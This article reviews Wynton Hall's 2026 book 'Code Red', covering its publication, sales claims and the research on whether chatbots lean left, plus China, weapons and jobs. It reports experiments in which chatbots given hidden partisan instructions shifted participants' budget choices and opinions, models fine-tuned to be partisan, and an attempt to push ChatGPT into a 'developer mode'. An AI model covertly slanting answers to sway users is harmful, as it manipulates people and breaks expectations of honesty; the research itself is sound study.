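# Wynton Hall's book "Code Red" (2026): publication, argument and reception

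## What is "Code Red", who wrote it and how did it reach readers?

*Code Red: The Left, the Right, China, and the Race to Control AI* is a book on the politics of artificial intelligence by Wynton Hall, the social media director of Breitbart News, a right-wing American news site. Broadside Books, the conservative imprint of HarperCollins, published it on 17 March 2026. Hall writes for American conservatives and argues that large technology companies are building left-wing views into AI systems, and that the right needs its own plan for the technology.

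The hardcover has 320 pages and a list price of $32.99, according to the *Code Red* (2026) page on NetGalley, a site where publishers offer digital copies to reviewers, librarians and booksellers. HarperCollins sells the e-book, which Apple Books' *Code Red* (2026) page dates to the same day. The HarperAudio audiobook, read by Jonathan Todd Ross, runs a little over eight hours.

The title is a pun. A "code red" is an emergency alert, and red is the colour of the Republican Party. In its description on NetGalley, the publisher adds that Americans need a "code" of principles drawn from the red side of politics. The description covers political bias in AI, job losses, competition with China, the raising of children, national security, "AI girlfriends" and religious faith. It opens with warnings from people who run AI companies, among them Elon Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and ends by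 calling the book "the conservative battle plan for the AI era". The book is a campaigning work for a general audience, and the publisher markets it as one.

Much of the argument about bias concerns chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text. The model builds its answer a fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Developers usually train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which gives them some influence over its tone, what it refuses to do and how it handles disputed subjects.

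### Hall's career

Hall has spent much of his working life writing books for other people. Breitbart credits him with ghostwriting 27 books. The biography on Audible's *Wynton Hall* page gives the same number but describes them as books he "authored or collaborated on", which is a looser description because collaborators, unlike most ghostwriters, may be credited on the cover. Ghostwriters often agree to keep their clients' names private, so either version is hard to check.

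Hall is known to have ghostwritten *Time to Get Tough*, Donald Trump's 2011 political book. Trump is now president, and his AI policy is the background to *Code Red*.

Hall also owns a ghostwriting and communications agency, and he was once a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. He is now a distinguished fellow of the Government Accountability Institute, a conservative research group led by the author Peter Schweizer, and has worked on its communications strategy. He has degrees from the University of Florida and Texas A&M. His career has been in political communication, and the biography published with the book lists no technical work on AI. He therefore probably relies on other people's research for his technical claims, and readers can judge those claims by the research he uses.

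### From the 2025 previews to the launch

In September 2025, six months before the book came out, Hall gave a talk on AI at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of the nationalist and populist right. The audience was already uneasy about AI, and WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that the subject seemed to be on everyone's mind. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, denounced AI from the main stage, and the organisers gave it two breakout sessions. In one of them, even Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the White House's AI Action Plan, warned that a tiny error could send the country badly off course.

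That plan, which the administration released in the summer of 2025, aimed to speed up AI development and cut regulation. It also prompted Politico's interview with Hall the same month. The article was titled "Trump loves AI, and the MAGA world is getting worried", and Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'* summarises its main finding as a rift between Trump, who is close to technology executives, and his voters, who distrust them.

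Hall's own contribution was small. He told Politico that conservatives worried about child safety and mental health, and he named transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, as another "real concern". In *Trump’s Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI*, a report for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins presents Hall as agreeing with Trump's critics. In the quotations, however, Hall describes what worries other conservatives and does not judge Trump or the plan.

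Broadside had announced the book by the end of 2025, and the cover followed in December. Around publication, the New York Post, a conservative tabloid, ran an excerpt that covered AI and war, among other topics, and Hall appeared on the paper's podcast. The host began with the fighting in Iran, as a current example of AI changing warfare, before turning to the book. The timing was useful for Hall, who had a chapter's worth of material on the military. News Corp owns both the Post and HarperCollins, Broadside's parent company.

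Hall also promoted the book on talk radio. On a Chicago station, the host Dan Proft raised an investor's argument that Musk's company xAI would win the AI race. According to the account that accompanies Chicago's Morning Answer's *AI Race Is a Multifront War*, Hall replied that it mattered more whether the United States as a whole beat China, then moved quickly to the stock market and military power. The exchange seems typical of how Hall promoted the book. A host would bring up the week's AI news, and Hall would turn it into a question of national politics.

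### Who endorsed it

Three of the five endorsements used to promote the book come from Hall's colleagues. Schweizer calls *Code Red* "one of the most important books in years", and the publisher puts that line first. The NetGalley page identifies him as a number one New York Times bestselling author but does not mention that he leads the institute where Hall is a fellow. Alex Marlow, Breitbart's editor-in-chief, and Larry Solov, its chief executive, are praising a book by a member of their own senior staff. The praise may be sincere, but a buyer learns little from it about how the book would strike someone with no stake in its success.

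The other two have no known working relationship with Hall. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, calls the book "a must-read", and the publisher notes that *Time* magazine has named her among the most influential people in AI. Wilkins reports that in 2025, before the book appeared, Blackburn objected to a provision in Trump's main budget bill that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI, arguing that it could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Hall's book addresses the same concerns. The journalist Michael Shellenberger, who has written at length about what he regards as censorship by technology platforms, calls the book illuminating, alarming and essential.

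The endorsements from Blackburn and Shellenberger are the better evidence of interest beyond Breitbart. But publishers choose their blurbs, and none of the five endorsers is an AI researcher. The endorsements show which political circles welcomed the book, but they are very weak evidence of whether its technical claims are right.

### How well it sold

The publisher now describes *Code Red* as "a New York Times bestseller", without naming a list. Breitbart reported that the book was 13th on "the" New York Times list, but the newspaper has several. It ranks hardcover nonfiction separately from paperbacks and from advice books, and it has another list that combines print and e-book sales.

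*Code Red* is not among the 15 titles on the New York Times' *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2026) list dated 5 April. The list covers sales in the week ending 21 March, and the book came out on the Tuesday of that week.

Books on related subjects did make the newspaper's hardcover list in *Code Red*'s launch week. *Killed to Order*, a book about the Chinese Communist Party by Jan Jekielek of the Epoch Times, was eighth. *Mobilize*, whose lead author is the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, was ninth. *Code Red* also ranked below an older book from its own imprint, Broadside. Senator John Kennedy's *How to Test Negative for Stupid*, on sale since October, was 15th.

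The most likely source of the 13th place is the combined print and e-book nonfiction list, though nobody has confirmed this. If Breitbart's figure refers to launch week, at least 15 nonfiction titles ranked above *Code Red* in hardcover but only 12 did on the combined list, so at least three books dropped behind it once e-books counted. That would suggest unusually strong e-book sales, which is plausible for an author whose day job is reaching people online. It is also unknown how many weeks the book stayed on the list. Breitbart's claim and the hardcover list can both be accurate, since "New York Times bestseller" doesn't specify which list.

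A book's place on a Times list also depends on whether editors decide to count bulk purchases. Fortune (2019) explained the rules when Donald Trump Jr.'s book *Triggered* reached the list with a dagger beside its title, the newspaper's mark for such purchases. There is no evidence of bulk buying for *Code Red*, but any dagger would appear on the list that ranked it, so the question stays open until someone identifies that list.

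A second measure is the bestseller list in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, which uses sales data that Circana BookScan collects from bookshops, wholesalers and distributors. *Code Red* does not appear in the magazine's hardcover nonfiction top ten for launch week (Publishers Weekly, 2026) or in the longer 15-place version, *Publisher’s Weekly Hardcover Bestsellers* (2026), dated 30 March. It is also absent from the magazine's 6 April list, so it did not enter the top 15 a week after launch.

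These absences matter somewhat less than the book's absence from the Times hardcover list, because Publishers Weekly ranks cookbooks alongside political books. Three of its top ten that week were cookbooks, including number one. The Times puts most cookbooks on its advice list, which leaves more room on the hardcover list for a book like Hall's.

No unit sales figures for *Code Red* are public. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2026), an earlier BookScan table, offers the closest comparison. It lists copies sold at each rank for the week ending 10 January. The top title sold 29,882 copies, the tenth 5,257, the fifteenth 4,262 and the twenty-fifth 3,219. If the week of 21 March was similar, a book outside the top 15 sold fewer than about 4,300 hardcovers. This is a rough upper limit that excludes e-books and audiobooks, and actual hardcover sales could be anywhere below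 it, whether 4,000 copies or 400.

Sales are even harder to estimate from Amazon's rankings, which update in close to real time, whereas the Times list covers a completed week. "Movers and Shakers", an Amazon chart that authors and publishers like to quote, ranks products by the percentage improvement in their sales rank over the past 24 hours, not by sales. A book that climbs from 5,000th to 100th shows a gain of 4,900 per cent, while one that climbs from second to first shows a gain of 100 per cent despite selling far more copies. A new book that starts with almost no sales can therefore do very well on this chart for a day after a burst of television or radio coverage.

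## What is the book's main thesis, and how strong is its evidence that AI leans left?

Hall's thesis is that AI is becoming a form of political power and that the left currently holds it. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, he argues that AI increasingly shapes what people see online, how children learn and who dies in war, which gives its builders influence over all three. He says that nobody can opt out, because AI is already part of daily life, and that its builders lean left and are "quietly hard-coding left-wing ideology" into their systems. He concludes that conservatives urgently need the "code" of the title, because the left is already using AI as a weapon while the right fails to notice the danger.

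Hall's claim that AI leans left makes the rest of the book partisan. His worries about jobs, China and children would still stand if chatbots had no political lean, but they would be a weaker reason for a separate conservative plan. The publisher also lists bias first among the book's seven selling points, which are not chapter titles.

Hall argues that people in the technology industry donate mostly to Democrats and that their chatbots give left-leaning answers. He says a chatbot gives one confident answer, while a search engine gives a page of links to compare, and that users accept the chatbot's answer because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when it is wrong. He concludes that these answers change how people vote. Research supports the claim about left-leaning answers fairly well, and one experiment suggests that a partisan chatbot can shift opinions.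 The rest of his argument is inference, some of it reasonable.

### What "99% of Americans use AI" counts

To support the point about opting out, the publisher says that 99% of Americans use AI, most of them without realising it. The description gives no source, but the number matches a survey that Gallup (2025) ran with the technology investor Telescope. In late 2024 Gallup asked 3,975 adults about six common kinds of product, and 99% had used at least one in the past week. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. A person who had used only a weather app therefore counted as an AI user. When Gallup asked directly, 36% said they had used an AI product that week.

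The figure is sound for what it measures, but it gives little support to an argument about chatbots. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports it alongside narrower counts. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 56% of adults used AI tools, and in a Pew survey only 33% had ever used a chatbot. Chatbot use has grown since, but the differences show how much the result depends on the definition of AI use. Hall could fairly answer that social media feeds also use AI to choose which political posts people see. But feeds work differently from chatbots, and the studies he cites as evidence of bias did not test feeds.

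### How researchers measured the lean

The best-known of those studies, *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, *Public Choice*, 2023), compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while playing a Democrat or a Republican. The team used version 3.5 of ChatGPT in spring 2023, according to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works.

The researchers took their questions from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers gave it the whole questionnaire 100 times in each role, shuffling the order of the questions. They averaged the answers to each question for each role, then calculated how closely the sets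 of averages matched. A score of 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions.

ChatGPT's ordinary answers correlated at 0.96 with the answers it gave in the role of a Democrat. Their correlation with its answers as a Republican was −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The ordinary answers also correlated at 0.97 with its answers as a supporter of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president, and at 0.98 with its answers as a Labour voter in Britain. As a check, the team asked 62 politically neutral questions. The ordinary answers to these agreed strongly with those of both American roles, so the party labels alone did not create the gap.

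The study's design is weak because it compares ChatGPT's ordinary answers with the answers ChatGPT gives when playing a Democrat or a Republican. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, a set of comments for journalists, Stuart Armstrong of the start-up Aligned AI objected that a chatbot that is bad at playing a Republican will look biased even if its ordinary answers are fair. One of the study's own results partly supports this objection. When ChatGPT played a member of the military, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican, although American service members lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues count this as further evidence of bias, but it is also evidence that ChatGPT was poor at impersonating people, which the main result depends on it doing well.

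Armstrong also pointed out that many political questions have factual answers. If one side is right more often on those, an accurate chatbot will agree with that side more often, and the study did not check accuracy.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) tested 24 chatbots without asking them to impersonate anyone. The sample included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each chatbot took 11 political tests ten times between December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass, where each scale runs from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on economics (left of centre) and −4.19 on social questions (towards the libertarian end). Most of the other tests also put most of the chatbots on the left. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist, and Rozado could not explain why.

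This is stronger evidence than the ChatGPT study because it covers many models and uses more than one questionnaire. However, the questionnaires vary in quality. Rozado chose them partly by their ranking in Google's search results, and one, the Political Coordinates Test, is on a website that also offers a quiz matching users to Greek gods.

### What forced choices hide

The most serious criticism concerns the multiple-choice format. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass to language models and found that ten had pressed the models to pick one of the listed answers. They then ran the test on ten models without that pressure. Four of the ten, including three of the four GPT models, gave no usable answers. The team read 100 of the unusable answers from across the ten models and found that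 63 set out arguments for both sides.

This matters for Hall's case because few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A user who asks an open question and gets both sides of the argument has not received a left-wing answer, even if the same model would lean left when forced to pick an option.

Small changes in wording also shifted the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That is a bigger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart. The team also asked two models to write opinion pieces and similar texts, and told them to take a clear stance. For about a third of the 62 statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version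 but disagreed in these texts. When such a change affected the economic score, it usually moved the model to the right.

So the multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the economic lean, but they probably did not create it. In the same team's wording experiment, both models' positions shifted across the ten phrasings but always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

Rozado replies in much the same way that a spinning arrow should point in random directions, whereas his results pointed the same way across models, repeated runs and nearly all the tests. He considers the objection to forced choices more valid and calls for research on open-ended answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defends the Political Compass as a consistent way to compare models on a large scale, but concedes that it cannot capture the full range of a model's political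 reasoning.

The tests are decent evidence that chatbots of that period leaned left when they had to choose an answer, but poor evidence of how far left any one chatbot leaned or how often an ordinary user would notice.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The main studies Hall cites tested models that developers had replaced by the time *Code Red* came out. Later research, often with better methods, mostly finds the same leftward lean. In a follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado added three other kinds of measurement to the questionnaires and still found chatbots left of centre on average. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research that compared AI-written text with the language of members of Congress and found that it was closer to the language of Democrats.

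The same paper summarises a study in which people rated chatbots' answers. They perceived a leftward slant across a range of models and preferred more neutral replies. User ratings avoid the forced-choice problem because people judge the text they would actually read. But the ratings don't show whether an answer is accurate, and some readers may see a correct answer as slanted.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites two more results. A 2024 study of 43 models found that 76% preferred the Democrats in that year's presidential race. In 2025 Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, gave leading models 2,500 political statements, and all of them scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

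*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2025) found that both the size and the direction of ChatGPT's skew depended on the theme, which fits poorly with a thesis of blanket indoctrination. But it also reported a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American, which is close to what Hall's readers complain about.

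OpenAI and Anthropic also each published tests of political even-handedness in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic gives a model matching requests from the left and the right and compares how well it handles them. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but both companies have an interest in how their own products score.

### Where the lean comes from

Measuring a political lean in an LLM does not show that the lean was "hard-coded", which in programming means written into the software as a fixed rule. An LLM's political answers mostly emerge from its training, and a developer can produce a lean without intending to.

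However lopsided the donations are, they cannot show that anyone slanted a model on purpose. They come from whole workforces, including salespeople and lawyers who don't work on the models, and they don't show what the engineers did at work. A committed Democrat might train a model to be neutral, and a model might end up slanted by accident even if the company that made it had no political aims.

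Comparing companies is more informative. Rozado's 24 chatbots included models from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba, and he was struck by how similar the results were across organisations. If a lean extends to companies with little involvement in American elections, donations to Democrats are unlikely to be the main cause. Rozado suggests that the lean may have spread because other developers trained their models on text from ChatGPT, but he doubts that this explains every case.

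Researchers have also tried to find the stage of training at which the lean appears. Rozado tested five "base" models, which developers had not yet trained for conversation. They scored near the centre, but he calls the result inconclusive because they often gave incoherent answers and their scores looked much like random guessing. A reliable centrist score would have suggested that the lean comes from conversational training, where developers have more direct control. In his follow-up, he found a very mild left lean in base models using the three additional methods. Some of the slant may therefore come from the text that models learn from before conversational training.

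Motoki and colleagues could not identify the source either, but they think the training data and the algorithm both probably contribute. They tried to push ChatGPT into a "developer mode" to find out whether it had biased instructions. It replied that it was unbiased, which is no evidence either way.

Rozado showed that it is easy to slant a model deliberately. He trained a version of GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages, some from conservative magazines and authors and some generated by AI, and this "RightWingGPT" moved to the right on his tests. A left-wing version moved the other way. A company could build a partisan chatbot at modest cost, so Hall has good reason to want the companies scrutinized. But the publisher's wording goes well beyond the research, because Rozado explicitly warns against reading his results as evidence that companies injected politics on purpose. He suggests that the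 lean may be an unintended by-product of the instructions given to the people who rate answers, or of prevailing cultural norms.

Federal policy also addresses intentional bias in AI. On 23 July 2025, eight months before the book's publication, Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only LLMs that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not directly control the chatbots that companies sell to the public.

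The order's main example is an AI model, Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures in early 2024. Google paused the feature and said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The episode fits the word "hard-coding" better than anything in the chatbot studies, because engineers made a deliberate choice with political overtones. But the strange results were a mistake, and they were pictures, not answers to political questions.

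### Can a slanted chatbot change votes?

The experiment Hall cites on persuasion almost certainly comes from *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, and assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while the third stayed neutral. The researchers told participants only afterward that a chatbot might be biased.

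In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by an average of 5 percentage points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. These are sizeable shifts after a short conversation. On this evidence, the danger comes from any partisan chatbot, including a conservative one.

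Results from the other task were less consistent. Participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects before and after discussing them with the chatbot. The liberal version reduced both Republicans' and Democrats' support for two subjects that conservatives tend to favour, including covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. It raised support for two that liberals tend to favour, including a wildlife law called the Lacey Act of 1900, no more than the neutral version did. Fisher and colleagues noticed that the neutral version had also moved both parties in the liberal direction, which left little room for the liberal version to move them further.

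That result helps Hall's argument, since the neutral version is the closest of the three to an ordinary chatbot. But it is not necessarily a sign of bias. Someone who has just learned what a wildlife law does may support it for that reason alone.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence about automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. Of the people who talked to a partisan version, 54% recognised that it was biased. The researchers found no sign that recognising the bias protected people from its influence, though they caution that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly seemed somewhat less affected, but that finding is tentative. These results are compatible with automation bias, but the study could not test whether people defer to a chatbot when it is wrong, because a city budget has no correct answer.

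The claim about search engines has a similar gap. In the opinion task, about 81% of participants began by asking what the subject was, much as they might have on Google. But no group used a search engine, so the experiment cannot show that one confident answer persuades people more than a page of links.

Fisher and colleagues measured opinions rather than votes, and did so immediately after the conversations, without checking whether the changes lasted. They think biased chatbots could affect elections, and they cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8% of its viewers to switch to voting Republican. So slanted media can change votes, and it would be surprising if chatbots never did.

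But the partisan versions in this experiment were instructed to take a side. Without those instructions, the same model declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass statements. None of Hall's three studies measured how much a chatbot's ordinary lean sways voters over months of use on subjects they already know and care about.

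## What does the book say about China, weapons, jobs and children, and what does it propose?

Hall's other main reason for urgency is China. He wants the United States to "beat China without becoming China", which means staying ahead in AI while refusing to build a surveillance state at home. These aims can conflict, because looser limits on the government's use of AI might help in a race but would also make it easier to spy on Americans.

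### Is there a race, and who is ahead?

Hall gives an economic reason for the race and a military one. He told Dan Proft in an interview, according to Chicago's Morning Answer, that about a third of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on seven technology firms that have bet heavily on AI. He also said that whoever dominates AI will dominate the battlefield, from encryption and cybersecurity to missiles, and that China has had an explicit plan since 2017 to dominate AI by 2030.

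The plan is broader than Hall makes it sound. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) describes it as a high-level design for bringing AI into China's society, economy and national security. The plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a wider goal than military dominance. The Pentagon had already set up Project Maven, its programme to speed up the use of machine learning, three months before China published the plan.

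The two countries may not be racing towards the same thing. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He described a broad effort that runs from chips to everyday applications. Hall's talk of dominance is most convincing if AI can soon improve itself, a possibility he raised with Proft, because a small lead could then become permanent. If Beijing mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy, each country could lead in a different area. However, Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, and the government's aims could change.

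The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. From satellite images of the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, they estimated how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

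They concluded that the chips now running at the site have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

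Comparing two sites isn't enough to show which country is ahead, but chip production also suggests that the United States leads. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, the target year in China's plan. The ratio somewhat overstates the national gap, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei is not China's only chip designer.

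China's clearest advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a lack of chips.

### The chips Hall wants to keep from China

Hall wants to preserve the American lead by controlling chokepoints, the few places in a supply chain where one country can cut off another. The most important is the advanced AI chip, on which the United States introduced export controls in 2022. Hall told Proft that both parties broadly agree on keeping Nvidia's most advanced chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, out of China.

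The H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, is a harder case. Two months before *Code Red* came out, the Trump administration relaxed the rules on selling the chip to China. Officials had previously refused licences by default. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from 15 January 2026 they could consider applications case by case if exporters met strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers had enough supply.

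Hall was cautious about this in the Chicago interview. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had said the sales would help China overtake the United States and would raise the price of laptops and phones. Hall pointed out that consumer devices do not use the H200. Warren could still be right about prices, because AI chips compete with phones and laptops for memory and factory capacity. Hall defended export controls on the most sensitive chips but, in the station's account, did not say whether the H200 should be one of them.

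The case for including the H200 is strong if the aim is to keep China behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if exporters sent three million H200s to China in 2026, the country would gain an amount of AI computing power that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029.

Actual sales fell well short of that, partly because China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so that stockpile has roughly seven times the computing power that Cottier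 and Bye found at Horinger.

Beijing's restrictions expose a weakness in the chokepoint strategy. A supplier has leverage only while the buyer needs its product, and every cut-off gives China another reason to build its own. The production figures suggest that for now China cannot do so quickly, which supports Hall's argument, but the argument weakens the longer the controls have to last.

Controls on shipping chips also fail if a Chinese company can rent them in another country. The Commerce Department tried to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

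The rule requires sellers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, less than 1% of Horinger's estimated capacity. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials fear buyers will pass the chips on, though it exempts many American companies.

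The rule fits Hall's reasoning, but it is stricter than anything he asked for in the Chicago interview. He talked there about which chips should reach China and did not discuss who could use them remotely.

### Who would stop a surveillance state?

A dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over a $200 million government contract was an early test of the second half of Hall's slogan. The government wanted to be able to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

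Hall sided with the government. He told Proft that the commander-in-chief must have the final say over military AI and that a supplier's terms of service must not override that authority. He called safety and security essential but did not want AI companies to define them alone.

There is a good democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that can forbid surveillance today could forbid something voters want tomorrow. But "all lawful purposes" protects people only from what the law already prohibits. Someone who rejects the company's limits and also opposes a surveillance state needs Congress or the courts to set limits. Hall's position in the interview therefore depends on legislation he did not spell out.

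### Weapons that anyone can build

In the New York Post's excerpt, Hall argues that autonomous weapons are harder to control than the nuclear weapons they are often compared to, because cheap parts and spreading software put autonomous weapons within reach of terrorists and other non-state groups.

The contrast is sound. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make, and the plants that make them are large enough for inspectors to monitor. A small attack drone needs motors, batteries, a camera and a modest computer, all of which have ordinary civilian uses. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and governments have no way to count copies of a targeting program as they can count warheads under a treaty.

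The economics also support Hall. Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that American missiles cost millions of dollars each and that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. He adds that the United States has fallen far behind China in making drones, robots and batteries. A country can therefore lead in data centres and still be at a disadvantage in a war fought with cheap machines.

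Researchers connected with the American military also take the threat from non-state groups seriously. The US Army War College's *The Weaponization of AI* introduces a book on AI in terrorism and warfare. The book includes a chapter by the Hungarian researcher Gábor Nyáry on how AI could change these groups' tactics and organisation.

Cheap drones are not necessarily autonomous, though, so a low price alone doesn't show that small groups have autonomous ones. A group can already do great damage with drones that people steer by remote control. Autonomy would be a serious advantage because it would let the group launch more drones than it has pilots and would make radio jamming less effective.

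The argument also implies a limit to what chip controls can achieve. Licences for data-centre chips may slow China's development of the most advanced AI, but they will do little about a drone that runs on the kind of chip found in a phone. In discussing China, Hall assumes that the United States can deny a rival the technology, but in discussing autonomous weapons he assumes that nobody can. Both assumptions can be true, but they call for different policies, and the second supports defences against drones more than export controls.

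Hall's broader answer is peace through strength, the principle that a powerful military deters attack. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) predicts that autonomous weapons may make wars more frequent, even if each one kills fewer civilians. Soldiers' deaths make endless war politically difficult for an attacking country, and a country that can send machines instead faces less pressure at home. For Hall to be right, deterrence has to outweigh this predicted effect.

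### Racing with brakes

Hall calls for weapons to have a kill switch, which shuts a system down, and human override, which lets a person overrule its decisions. These demands are hard to reconcile with a race, because each side has a reason to drop any safeguard that slows it down and to suspect that the other already has.

Some safeguards conflict with winning more than others. A kill switch barely hinders a weapon until someone uses it. Requiring a person to approve every strike slows every engagement, and an enemy who skips that step will shoot first. Hall's two demands are toward the less restrictive end, so he can consistently make them and still want to win.

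However, an operator can use an override to stop a distant weapon only if the signal gets through, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working when an enemy jams communications. A designer could make the weapon shut down whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could disable it by jamming. If the weapon keeps operating instead, the operator loses the override just when the fighting is most confused. Even when the override works, an operator may never use it because of automation bias.

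The Pentagon is expanding its use of these systems. In the autumn of 2026 Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, announced Project Meridian and a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, an article for The Intercept, that the plans invite conflicts of interest and lack oversight. If Turse is right, that is a problem for Hall's position in the Anthropic dispute, because Hall trusts the chain of command with the final decision, and the safeguards he wants depend on how well that chain is supervised.

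A country that is far ahead in computing power can give up some of its lead for testing and safeguards. The more effective export controls are, the weaker competition becomes as a reason to skip these precautions.

### Jobs, children, companions and faith

Hall argues that elites can use the job losses AI causes to make people dependent on them. People who live on a payment instead of a wage lose some independence, because they have to worry about who controls the payment and on what terms. The argument applies most naturally to proposals for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which several technology executives have supported as an answer to automation.

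Hall's argument combines a forecast about job losses with an accusation that people intend to create dependency. AI may destroy many jobs without anyone intending that, just as a chatbot may lean left without anyone having planned it. A badly designed benefit could leave people powerless even if its supporters meant well, so dependency is a reasonable worry even without the accusation. Hall would have a stronger case if he concentrated on who would control the payments and whether recipients could lose them for political reasons.

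Hall's argument about children starts from "cognitive offloading", which means using a tool for mental work that a person would otherwise do unaided. He wants children to learn grammar, logic and rhetoric before they rely on AI. These subjects made up the trivium, the first stage of a medieval liberal education, which many American Christian and classical schools have revived.

The order is important because students who can already build an argument are better able to check a chatbot's essay for gaps. Learning the skill first seems right when people need that skill to supervise the tool. The case is less clear for other skills, because people have always offloaded some mental work, to written notes and later to calculators, and have often used the time saved to learn something harder. A rule for schools would have to specify which skills come first and at what age.

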